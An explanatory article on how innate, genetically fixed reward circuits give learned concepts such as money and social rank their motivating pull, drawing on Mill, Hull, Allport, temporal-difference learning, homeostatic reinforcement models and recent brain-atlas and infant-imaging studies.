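# How inborn reward signals become attached to learned ideas such as money and rank

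## Innate rewards, learned values and the puzzle of wanting money

Humans are born wanting some things, such as food, warmth and relief from pain, and learn to want others. An adult may work forty years for a salary and a job title, though no gene can contain a description of either. Psychology and, more recently, computational neuroscience, which describes what the brain does as calculations, study how learned wants grow out of inborn ones. In many computational models of motivation, circuits deep in the brain, whose wiring the genome largely fixes, emit a signal when something good or bad happens. Other circuits learn from experience to predict that signal, and this learning gives ideas like "banknote" or "promotion" the power to motivate people.

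### Wanting money past its use

The desire for money is hard to explain biologically. Lea and Webley observe in *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006) that most strong human motives, such as hunger, steer people towards something that bears on survival or reproduction and have a recognisable version in related animals. The desire for money has neither property. A money instinct is also very unlikely, because money has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for much genetic adaptation to it, and people from societies without money take to it quickly when they move to a society that has it.

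Rank is a more mixed case than money. Chimpanzees have politics, and Lea and Webley are willing to speak of a "political instinct" in humans, but the forms that rank takes, such as a title or a corner office, are as much a product of culture as coins are. People also seem to care about relative position apart from what it buys. *Cognitive bias and how to improve sustainable decision making*, a review article, describes an experiment in which most participants chose to earn less as long as they earned more than their peers. This doesn't prove that they valued position for its own sake, since they could have reasoned that outearning their neighbours would get them a better house.

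Some people keep accumulating long after they could have any use for more. In the standard economic account, the life-cycle model, people save in order to spend later. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, compared that model with four surveys of American household finances from 1983 to 1995. Households at the 99th percentile held far more wealth, relative to their normal income, than the model produced, even when he made the simulated households so patient that they valued spending decades away as highly as spending today. The real ones did not noticeably run their wealth down in old age either. Heirs explain less than one might think: of the richest one percent, only 2 percent named an inheritance as their most important reason to save, and the elderly rich without children almost never said that they spent more than their income. (The surveys caught only a few hundred very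 wealthy households each time, and few of those were old and childless.)

Carroll concluded that the simplest model that fits the facts is one in which people either value wealth as an end in itself or get a steady supply of something like power or social status from unspent wealth. He adds that the two have the same practical effect on behaviour, so saving records cannot show which motive a person has.

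Newer work supports the pattern but doesn't settle why people accumulate wealth. Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, measured lifetime earnings directly and found that accumulation rises steeply with earnings, but only among the top earners. Gains in asset prices account for part of this rise, but not all of it. Ma and Toda (2025) proved that if the taste for wealth itself fades more slowly than the taste for consumption, a rich enough household saves a large fraction of its income.

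*Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people would earn more than they could use. Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button that interrupted it with a noise like sawing wood. Enough presses earned a chocolate, and everyone knew beforehand that they could not take leftovers away. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013), people who needed 20 presses per chocolate earned 10.7 on average and ate 4.3, while people who needed 120 presses earned 2.5. The first group therefore pressed roughly 214 times and the second 300, so a sixfold better rate of pay reduced the work by less than a third.

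Hsee and colleagues attribute this to "mindless accumulation", a tendency to work until tired instead of until one has enough. In a second experiment, with jokes instead of chocolates, participants first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9, close to the ideal of 6.6, while the rest earned 11.3. In another, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, people whose earnings were capped at 12 chocolates worked less and rated themselves happier. Evidently, people can accumulate a surplus through inattention alone, without having come to value it for its own sake. Hsee cautions that the experiments show a possibility and do not directly describe working life.

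### Means, ends and the vocabulary of value

Theories of decision-making define precisely what it means to want money as a means or as an end. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, explains the distinction by splitting a decision into beliefs about what leads to what and numbers for how desirable each outcome is. In his example, a person believes that opening the fridge will yield a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The chocolate has a desirability of 10 and the fridge zero. Opening the fridge is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. All of that value comes from the chocolate, so the fridge is a means and the chocolate is an end.

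Suppose the chocolate turns disgusting and its value drops to zero. Opening the fridge is now worth nothing, but if the fridge had acquired a value of its own, say 3, the person would keep opening it. Psychologists apply the same logic to animals in a procedure called devaluation. They make a reward unattractive, by overfeeding or sickness, and check whether the animal still wants the cue that used to come with it. On this account, a miser is someone for whom money has a value of its own.

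The models that try to explain where such numbers come from rely on a few terms:

- **Innate reward** is a signal, specified by the genome, that marks an event as good or bad without prior learning. Many authors call it primary reward. Everyday speech gives the name to the sugar, but in the models the reward is what the sugar sets off in the brain. The signal can also be negative, as with pain.
- **Value** is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or a thought.
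- **Prediction error** is the gap between the reward that the learner expected and the reward that arrives. It corrects the estimate.
- **A learned concept** is a pattern that the brain comes to represent through experience, such as "banknote", "senior lecturer" or "what my colleagues think of me".

The simplest rule that connects reward, value and prediction error is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which its two inventors devised to explain how animals learn that one event announces another:

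$$V(t+1) = V(t) + \alpha\,(R(t) - V(t))$$

Here *V(t)* is the value of a cue on trial *t*, *R(t)* is the reward received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error. If a tone always precedes a reward of 10 and α is 0.2, the tone's value rises from 0 to 2, 3.6, 4.88 and so on towards 10, while the error shrinks from 10 to 8 to 6.4. If the reward stops coming, the errors turn negative and the value falls. The matching decline in behaviour is called extinction. The rule treats each trial as a single unit. Temporal-difference (TD) learning extends it to chains of events by correcting each value using the next one.

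A value of this sort is a stored number, with no record of which reward produced it or whether that reward is still worth having. This gives a fairly concrete idea of how a means could become an end, because the brain keeps the value without the reasons for it. Rigoli argues that something like this happens in animals, but notes that researchers have studied it with lights and tones, and that it is unclear how it might work for an abstract concept.

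### The parts of the brain involved

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, tracks bodily needs such as hunger and drives many inborn behaviours. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, controls reflexes and has circuits that detect a few things, such as sudden motion or a face, with little or no learning. Midbrain dopamine neurons, a small group in the upper brainstem, release dopamine, a chemical messenger, into the striatum and cortex. Many researchers think that their firing signals a prediction error. The striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, receives much of that dopamine, and many models place learned values there. The amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, helps to attach emotional weight to cues, and experiments in rodents and monkeys suggest that it is involved when animals work for a cue alone. The cortex, the folded outer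 sheet of the brain, holds most of a person's knowledge of the world, including learned concepts.

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, according to an essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk. The learning subsystem (mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum) produces little useful output at first and learns within a lifetime. The steering subsystem (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem) follows evolved rules and supplies the signals that the learning subsystem learns from. The division is not perfectly sharp, because the steering circuits also change somewhat with experience, but far less than the cortex does.

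### Mill, Hull and Allport

The idea that a means can become an end is much older than this anatomy. John Stuart Mill used it in *Utilitarianism* (1861) to defend his claim that people desire only happiness as an end, which the love of money seemed to contradict. He argued that money is at first no more desirable than a "heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it for what it buys. Because they associate it with satisfying so many other desires, they come to want it for itself, sometimes more strongly as those other desires fade. Mill thought power and fame were a little different because some immediate pleasure seems to belong to them by nature, though most of the strength of the desire for them still comes from association. Lea and Webley describe the same asymmetry between money and rank.

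To defend his ethics, Mill argued that money becomes part of a person's happiness once the person wants it for itself. G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that it is a glaring contradiction to say that people desire only pleasure and also that they desire money for itself. The notion of a learned value avoids this dispute, because the value is a number attached to the idea of money, and a person can act on it without aiming at pleasure. Mill also wrote that people may go on willing what they no longer desire simply out of habit, and Hsee's button-pressers seem to have been doing something similar.

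In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, the Yale psychologist Clark Hull treated association as a law of learning and set out eighteen postulates from which he hoped to deduce the behaviour of mammals. His postulate of primary reinforcement describes the inborn part of the process. When an animal responds in the presence of a stimulus and the bodily signs of a need then diminish, the stimulus becomes more likely to evoke that response. A corollary on secondary reinforcement describes the learned part: a neutral stimulus that repeatedly and consistently accompanies reinforcement becomes reinforcing itself. Hull lets the original reinforcement be "primary or secondary", so the process can repeat. For example, a coin can become reinforcing because it buys bread, and a payslip can then become reinforcing because it is followed by coins.

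Hull's system leaves two things unexplained about money and rank. The first is how a promotion becomes rewarding. His neutral stimulus is an impulse from the sense organs, and a coin has a fairly constant look and feel, but a promotion does not. The news may come as a letter, a phone call or a nod in a corridor, and a person has to understand it before it can please them. The second, which the corollary doesn't address, is why a learned want should last once the original reward has gone.

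The psychologist Gordon Allport had already rejected accounts of this kind because learned wants persist. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them, much as a tree no longer lives off its seed. His examples include a wealthy banker who craves the sea he once sailed for a living, a miser who learned thrift in poverty and still hoards after escaping it, and a businessman who works himself into ill health long after becoming financially secure. Allport observed that these wants do not die out, whereas a dog's conditioned salivation does if food stops following the bell.

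Allport was developing Robert Woodworth's 1918 suggestion that mechanisms can become drives. He took seriously the standard objection that if practised means became motives, people would feel a burning urge to get dressed. He answered that a skill drives people only while it is imperfect. People soon master dressing, but never scholarship or craftsmanship. This answer would fit money fairly well, since no sum counts as finished, though Allport does not make this point.

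Allport's examples are vivid, but his evidence is weaker. The banker may no longer earn the wage that first took him to sea but still get something else from it, such as novelty, and the businessman may be working for admiration. To show that a motive has become independent, one would have to rule out every other reward that could be sustaining it. Allport's animal evidence has a similar problem. He cites rats that learned a habit when hungry and often performed it when full. In a later experiment that Rigoli describes, rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing after a large meal as long as no food came. Once they got the food on a full stomach, they stopped within a few trials. Apparently, they had never had the chance to learn that food is worth less to them when they are full. Functional autonomy is a good name for something that happens in human lives,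 but Allport offers no rule for which motives will become independent and which will fade.

### Three routes from innate reward to learned goals

One possible mechanism is that value spreads backwards from a reward to whatever reliably comes before it. A meal follows a purchase, the purchase follows having cash, and cash follows payday, so a learner that adjusts its estimate of each step's value towards its estimate for the next step will come to value payday. This adds a calculation to Hull's chain. The learner needs no inborn knowledge of money, only an inborn reward later in the chain.

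Byrnes adds a route that runs through the inborn reactions themselves. The essay in Asterisk gives the example of a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The steering subsystem has no representation of "scientist", and the genome cannot specify where in the cortex that concept will end up, which is the grounding problem. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains many learned circuits, which he calls short-term predictors or Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one inborn reaction, such as goosebumps or crying, from whatever the cortex is representing. The circuit becomes sensitive to concepts that tend to come before the reaction, and its output can then trigger the inborn circuitry in response to a thought alone. The essay is sympathetic to the theory but describes it as "far from validated in its details".

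People also adopt goals that their own rewards have not yet reinforced. Rigoli calls adopting another person's goals imitative incentive learning. He also suggests that people may infer abstract goals. Someone who has learned, through social approval, to like attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents may infer that these have "respecting tradition" in common, and then pursue it in situations where none of the three applies. Rigoli calls this second idea speculative, and it has not yet been tested experimentally.

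## What the hardwired reward circuits can detect and signal

An inborn circuit can respond only to things that the genome can specify in advance, such as sugar on the tongue, a burn or low blood glucose. These reach the nervous system by much the same path in every member of a species, but a salary does not. Everything that people later learn to want therefore starts from what the inborn circuits can detect.

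### Inputs, rules and outputs

The hypothalamus and brainstem have their own sensory channels. Byrnes lists several in *Two subsystems* (2026), part of his online series on the safety of brain-like AI. Taste signals reach a nucleus in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, as well as the taste area of the cortex. Some smells seem to arrive by an obscure pathway that bypasses the cortex. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, processes images from the eyes in parallel with the visual cortex. Sensors in the rest of the body supply information about pain, temperature and blood chemistry.

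The neuroscientist David Linden cites this doubling of the senses as an example of clumsy evolutionary design. Byrnes disagrees, for a reason central to his theory. A dark blob expanding above a mouse is often a diving bird, and mice have a brainstem detector for such blobs that connects directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have used the visual cortex as the detector, because the grounding problem applies to learned shapes as well as learned concepts. A detector in the brainstem is crude, but evolution can attach a reaction to it. In humans, experiments with newborns suggest that the brainstem also draws attention to faces and the sound of speech.

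Byrnes compares what these circuits compute to "business logic", the part of a program that implements specific rules, such as which form a company must file in California. For example, when the body is undernourished, one rule might produce a feeling of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce growth and fertility, and dull pain. The rules can contain a few adjustable settings. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won, and rats that repeatedly run dangerously short of salt develop a larger appetite for it.

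Some outputs of the hardwired circuits act directly on the body, triggering vomiting, goosebumps or flight. Others go to the learning subsystem, and the most important here is innate reward. Byrnes thinks innate reward explains how similar learning machinery can lead squirrels to bury nuts and humans to pursue status. He admits that a brainstem reward for "high social status" is an oversimplification.

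Stimulation experiments give some idea of the range of signals these circuits can produce. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews studies in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea or a state like social isolation. In human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair, shame and extreme generosity. This is good evidence that activity in these regions can set off complicated emotions, but it does not show that the regions can recognise the circumstances that call for them, since the electrode produces shame in a patient who has done nothing shameful.

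### Counting cell types

Byrnes calls what the learning subsystem does "learning from scratch", and he estimates that this subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain's volume. He rejects the evolutionary history in the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which a mammalian brain evolved on top of a reptilian one, although his division of the brain resembles that theory's. The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems, and fruit flies have a learning structure, the mushroom body, that he thinks shares an origin with the cortex.

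Chen and Macosko support the division with evidence from whole-brain cell atlases, which sort millions of individual mouse cells into types according to which genes are active in them. The atlases showed the greatest variety in the brainstem, hypothalamus and neighbouring deep structures. Many neuroscientists had expected to find it in the cortex, which one estimate had credited with as many as 1,000 cell types. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum contain far more neurons but mostly repeat the same types with modest local variations.

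Chen and Macosko's proposed explanation is that the two subsystems grow in different ways. A learning region gains capacity by adding copies of a standard unit, much as engineers enlarge an artificial neural network without rewriting its code. This would help explain how the human lineage doubled the size of its cortex in about six million years. An inborn behaviour, by contrast, needs its own machinery. Swallowing, for instance, requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in order while taking account of breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. Accordingly, the number of cell types rises steeply with the number of neurons across steering regions but slowly across learning regions.

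The atlases make it more plausible that evolution has put a great deal of specific design into the deep regions, but they are much weaker evidence about reward. Swallowing and breathing would require many specialised cells even if the brain had only a handful of innate rewards, and a catalogue of cell types doesn't show how many of them take part in motivation. A repetitive cortex could also still have inborn structure, because the genome could in principle wire the same types of cell differently in different places. The support is also less independent than it may look. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem concept and thank him for help with the writing, so his theory influenced their interpretation of the data, though not the data themselves.

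### Reward as the relief of a need

Food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, so an innate reward cannot be a fixed number attached to each taste. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, defined reward by its effect on the body. They describe the body's state as a list of quantities *h*, such as glucose and temperature, each with an ideal level or set point *h\**. The animal's "drive" is its overall distance from those set points:

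$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|h_i^* - h_{i,t}\right|^n}$$

The constants *m* and *n* determine how sharply drive grows as the body moves away from its ideal state. If an outcome changes the body by an amount *K*, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

If *n* = 4, *m* = 2 and the animal has only one need, drive is the square of the distance from the set point. An animal that is 5 units short of glucose has a drive of 25. A meal that supplies 2 units lowers this to 9, so the reward is 16. For an animal only 3 units short, the same meal lowers drive from 9 to 1, for a reward of 8. An animal already at the set point would end up 2 units over, and the reward would be −4.

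A second need reduces the reward for satisfying the first. Suppose the animal 3 units short of glucose is also 4 units short of water. Its drive is √(81 + 256), or about 18.4, and the meal reduces it only to about 16.0. The reward falls from 8 to 2.3, which fits the observation that a strong need makes animals less interested in satisfying others. The formula also favors a certain meal over a gamble with the same average size. For the animal that is 5 units short, a certain meal of 2 units gives a reward of 16, whereas an even chance of 4 units or nothing gives 12 on average.

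Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided it values earlier rewards more than later ones. Without that preference, each step away from a set point loses exactly as much reward as the step back gains, so a nearly fatal detour yields the same total reward as a direct path between the same two states.

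A reward for moving closer to a physiological set point can teach an animal to prepare for a need before it arises. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. In a simulation of the experiment, animals learned the same response because it reduced their deviation from the set point.

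The brain has to issue a reward before digestion. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it uses taste and smell to estimate what food or water will do to the body. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. That key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in another. Only the animals that could taste the water started using the yellow key, though it would have relieved thirst in both groups. The same idea explains the appeal of saccharin, which tastes as if it will meet a need but does not.

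Rats normally avoid strong salt solutions but drink them eagerly when short of sodium, and their dopamine response to the taste changes with this need. Drugs that block sodium channels on the tongue abolish the response. Sodium-depleted rats like lithium chloride as much as sodium chloride, because it activates the same taste fibres, but they do not like potassium chloride. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, tuned a one-need version of the model to the rats' avoidance of potassium, and it then reproduced the pattern of dopamine responses. They had to give the simulated rats an inborn estimate of a salty taste's value, because real rats show a dopamine response to the first infusion. The inborn circuit therefore seems to respond to the taste of sodium, which usually but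 not always means that sodium is present.

Reward can also depend on need without any set point. Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, multiply the physical amount of each reward by a motivation, μ, that changes over time. For salt, μ might be −1 in a well-supplied rat and +1 in a depleted one, so the same mouthful changes from punishment to reward. They then tested whether a learner needs μ as an input. A simulated agent moved among four rooms offering food, water, sleep and play, and its motivation for each grew while it was elsewhere. Touring all four rooms gave an average reward of 10/3 per step, against 1 for moving back and forth between two rooms. Networks that received the motivations as an input learned to tour all four when motivation could grow large enough to make it worthwhile. Of 41 networks that got the same rewards without that input, only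 one did. This suggests that inborn circuits should give the learning subsystem information about the body's current needs as well as reward.

Inborn rewards can't be limited to meeting bodily needs. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) collect the evidence that overturned Hull's view that all reward comes from reducing a biological need. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that exploring leads to food. Exploration also keeps its appeal without further pairing with food, whereas a learned reward usually fades without such pairing.

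Money also fits the formula badly, because a banknote brings no bodily variable closer to its set point. Any reward it produces has to depend on learning. Under the formula, reward should stop once the variable reaches its set point, but the wealthy households in Carroll's surveys kept saving well past any need their money could meet.

### Why evolution rewards intermediate goals

Evolution favours whatever leads to surviving offspring, but according to the essay in Asterisk, innate reward can't track survival and reproduction directly because those outcomes come too late to teach an animal anything. An animal needs rewards along the way, for things like warmth, play and exploration.

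Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested which rewards serve a learner best. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another, and these corners varied between lifetimes. Fitness, the stand-in for reproductive success, rose by one for every time step on which a creature was not hungry. Water did not add to fitness directly, but a thirsty creature could not eat. Each creature learned where to go by a form of temporal-difference learning, using one of 3,240 reward functions. Each function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Lifetimes lasted 75,000 steps.

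The best reward function looked like this:

| State of the creature | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A meal kept hunger away for only one step, so the creatures spent nearly all their time in the first two states. The difference of 0.04 between those states acted as a penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone contained such a penalty. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the creatures drank when they should have been eating.

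Given unlimited time, a creature rewarded only for eating would learn that water leads to food, so the thirst penalty is unnecessary in principle, but it speeds up learning. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, which used an evolutionary algorithm to look for better reward functions, is consistent with this. It identifies short lifetimes and varied or changing environments as the cases where such a search could be especially useful.

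In a second simulation, food was inside closed boxes and escaped unless the creature ate it one step after opening the lid. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of some 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box less unpleasant than a closed one for a hungry creature. Creatures with this reward function therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty, and already knew how when food appeared. Those with a purely fitness-based reward had to start learning then. To an observer, the early box-opening would look like play or curiosity.

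Singh and colleagues scored every candidate reward function on a list rather than simulating evolution, and they decided beforehand that the reward could depend on hunger, thirst and the state of the boxes. Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates evolution without a central scoring step. Agents inherit a reward function from a parent and learn during life, and their births and deaths depend on age and stored energy. Rewards for food and penalties for movement evolved from random starting points. Kanagawa and Doya also chose what the reward could respond to, so neither study shows how evolution finds a useful signal to base reward on.

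The simulations suggest a division of labour. The reward function captured what was true in every environment, such as the usefulness of water, while learned values captured what was true in one lifetime, such as which corner the water was in.

### How blank is the cortex at birth?

The argument that inborn circuits need separate detectors assumes that the genome can't store ready-made categories in the cortex. Byrnes defends this assumption in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026). He argues that the cortex has no useful content at birth, like a memory system that has not yet stored any memories. In his view, it can still have inborn learning rules, an inborn large-scale wiring plan and different learning rates in different areas.

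Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. Some developmental researchers attribute newborns' movements mainly to structures below the cortex. The cortex has a broadly similar structure throughout, though it handles tasks as different as vision and language, which makes sense if one learning method receives different inputs. The brain also contains many tiny granule cells, including about 50 billion in the adult cerebellum, and their detailed connections seem to be partly random. If so, the circuits that receive their output would have to learn how to interpret it. However, the direct evidence for random wiring comes from fruit flies, and Byrnes is unsure about vertebrates. He gives most weight to how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain. That is a reason for him to keep using it, but it is hard for anyone else to check.

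Many researchers disagree. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the mind contains specialised inborn modules. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of an AI model, in that it would give the cortex useful abilities from the start.

Recent brain scans of infants bear on the dispute. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) showed awake infants in a scanner pictures from 12 categories, including cats, trees and shopping carts, and obtained usable data from 101 two-month-olds. At that age, activity patterns in the visual cortex on the underside of the brain already distinguished the categories, and living from non-living things, after the researchers controlled for size, colour and shape. The correlation between these patterns and a simple living/non-living scheme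 was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

These results can be used to argue that the categories are inborn or that they are learned. Two-month-olds see poorly and have seen little, which makes such early categories surprising if they come from experience alone. An area on the side of the brain that handles objects at an earlier stage of processing showed no reliable organisation at that age, so the categories don't seem to develop in order from simple features to complex ones. But the infants' patterns more closely matched those of an artificial neural network trained on images than those of an untrained one, which shows that experience could in principle supply the relevant features. Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn. O'Doherty and colleagues leave the question open and suggest a mixture of inborn responsiveness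 and rapid learning.

Such scans are also hard to use against Byrnes because his hypothesis is about whether cortical activity is useful to the animal before learning, and infants' looking behaviour shows no sensitivity to the living/non-living distinction until about ten months. A cortical circuit that guided adaptive behaviour without any learning would be much stronger evidence against him, though he allows for minor exceptions.

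Whether the cortex has inborn categories hardly matters for money, because a cortex that could tell animals from furniture at birth would still have to learn what a banknote is. It could matter a good deal for rank and good opinion, since humans have always lived among other people and evolution has had time to adapt the brain to them. If the cortex had an inborn place for faces, the steering subsystem might be able to detect that someone is present by reading from that fixed location. O'Doherty and colleagues left faces out of their pictures because humans probably have specialised mechanisms for them.

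## How value moves back from a reward to what precedes it

Inborn circuits respond to a meal, but the decisions that lead to it come much earlier, such as taking a job or waiting for payday. Temporal-difference (TD) learning passes value back from the meal to these earlier steps. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought the method into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, trace it to data on how animals learn to predict, and note that engineers have since used it widely.

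### Deriving the rule

The value of a situation is the total reward that a learner can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V(t) = E[\,r(t) + \gamma\, r(t+1) + \gamma^2 r(t+2) + \dots]$$

Here *r(t)* is the innate reward at time *t*, and *E* means the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces a reward more the further away it is. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 one step ahead and 8.1 two steps ahead.

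Everything after the first term is just γ times the value of the next moment, so the formula shortens to:

$$V(t) = E[\,r(t) + \gamma\, V(t+1)]$$

This means that neighbouring values have to agree. If a learner's estimate for the present differs from the incoming reward plus the discounted estimate for the next moment, something is wrong, and the size of the mismatch is the prediction error, δ:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\, V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

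The learner then corrects the present estimate by a fraction α of the error, where α is the learning rate:

$$V(\text{now}) \leftarrow V(\text{now}) + \alpha\,\delta$$

This would be the Rescorla–Wagner rule without the middle term, γV(next). That term lets an animal use each estimate to correct the one before it. Otherwise, as Schultz and colleagues point out, the animal would have to wait for all its future rewards to arrive and remember in the meantime which estimates to correct.

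### From a meal to a promotion

Suppose a person hears news of a promotion (A), later holds a banknote (B), and then buys a meal, which gives a reward of 10. Only the meal sets off an innate reward, so A and B both start with a value of zero. The learning rate is 0.5 and the discount is 0.9. On each pass, the person updates A before B because the news comes first. The meal comes only on the first three passes.

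| Pass | Meal | Error at A | New value of A | Error at B | New value of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | none | 3.4 | 6.2 | −8.75 | 4.4 |
| 5 | none | −2.25 | 5.1 | −4.4 | 2.2 |
| 6 | none | −3.1 | 3.5 | −2.2 | 1.1 |

On the first pass the news gains no value, because it leads to a banknote that is still worthless to the learner. The meal then gives an error of 10 − 0 = 10, and half of that is added to the banknote's value, B. On the second pass the news leads to a banknote worth 5, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its value, A, rises to 2.25. By the end of the third pass A is 4.5 and B is 8.75. If the meals continued, B would approach 10, A would approach 9, and the errors would approach zero. The news of the promotion gains its value through the banknote, so the learner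 never has to connect it directly with the meal.

Value moves back only one step per pass. A job application that came before the news would gain no value until the third pass, and the first step in a chain of fifty would not change until the fiftieth. Many versions of the algorithm therefore add an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent events that lets one reward correct several estimates at once.

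Discounting also limits how valuable a distant means can become. The value of a state ten steps before the banknote could never settle above about 3.5, and the value of the banknote itself could never settle above that of the rewards it leads to. Yet Mill observed that people sometimes want money more strongly than the things it buys. Plain TD learning can explain why money has value, but not why that value would stay above the value of what it buys.

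### When the meal stops coming

On the fourth pass there is no meal, and the banknote loses half its value. The promotion still gains, from 4.5 to about 6.2, because its value is updated before the missing meal lowers the banknote's, using the banknote's old value of 8.75. The idea furthest from the reward therefore briefly becomes more attractive even though the reward has gone. On the fifth pass the promotion is still above its third-pass value, but by the tenth it is below 0.5 and the banknote is below 0.1.

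How long the value lasts depends on the learning rate and on how often the person goes through the sequence, because the rule changes only the estimates for states the learner visits. Allport's banker, who craves the sea but no longer sails, may never take the disappointing voyage that would correct his estimate. A miser who counts his coins every day and never spends them is much harder to explain. Each time he counts them, he goes through the sequence again without getting a meal, so plain TD learning predicts that he will eventually lose interest.

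Pavlov's laboratory found in dogs that value spreads backward but is easily lost. A dog learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome that came before food. Pavlov's assistant then showed it a black square just before the metronome, without food, and within ten trials the dog salivated at the square. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the square no value because no food followed it, but TD learning gives it some because the metronome already has value. Each of these trials also weakens the metronome's value, which helps explain why experimenters have trouble building longer chains unless they keep mixing in trials with food.

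Sometimes a cue's pull changes faster than the rule allows. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, argue that a new bodily state can change how much an animal wants a cue before the animal has relearned the cue's value. For example, an animal that has never been short of salt can start to want a cue for salt as soon as it needs some. Their model adjusts the learned value by a factor κ, which is below 1 when the animal is full and above 1 when it has an appetite. When κ is 1, the model reduces to ordinary TD learning.

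In Zhang and colleagues' model, a person in the promotion example who had just eaten might have a κ of 0.2, and the banknote's pull would drop at once from 8.75 to 1.75. The stored value would remain, so the pull would return with hunger. Under plain TD learning, the pull would stay at 8.75 until the person bought a meal on a full stomach and didn't enjoy it.

### How value guides action

A learner needs more than values to know what to do. Schultz and colleagues give the example of a rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze and reaches a dead end many steps later. The rat has to work out which turn was the mistake, an instance of the credit assignment problem.

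The actor–critic arrangement splits the learner into two parts. The critic learns the value of each state by the temporal-difference (TD) rule. The actor stores how strongly the learner tends to take each action in each state. Both learn from the critic's prediction error. A positive error strengthens the action just taken, and a negative error weakens it. Many models place the critic in the lower (ventral) part of the striatum and the actor in the upper (dorsal) part, both of which receive dopamine.

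Suppose the person who hears of the promotion can either take the new post, which leads to the banknote, or let the offer lapse, which leads to nothing. On the second pass they take the post and reach a banknote worth 5. The error is +4.5, so the actor becomes more likely to take the post next time, although the person has not eaten yet. The banknote is now a conditioned reinforcer, a once neutral thing that strengthens behaviour because it has come to predict reward. If the person let the offer lapse on the third pass, the error would be 0 − 2.25 = −2.25, and that choice would become less likely.

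On the fourth pass, the meal fails to arrive, but reaching the banknote beforehand still gives a positive error of about 3.4, so the actor strengthens the habit of taking the post. Once A is 9 and B is 10, a banknote that comes exactly as expected gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 and no longer strengthens anything. In this model, a routine salary therefore leads to no new learning unless there is an unexpected raise.

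Learning from prediction errors one choice at a time doesn't always lead to the best outcome. In *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) had a simple model choose between two decks of cards. The payoff from each deck depended on how many of the last 40 choices had come from deck A. The model settled on taking 30 to 41 percent of its cards from deck A, close to the point where both decks paid the same, though other mixtures would have paid more. In preliminary experiments, people also tended to get stuck there.

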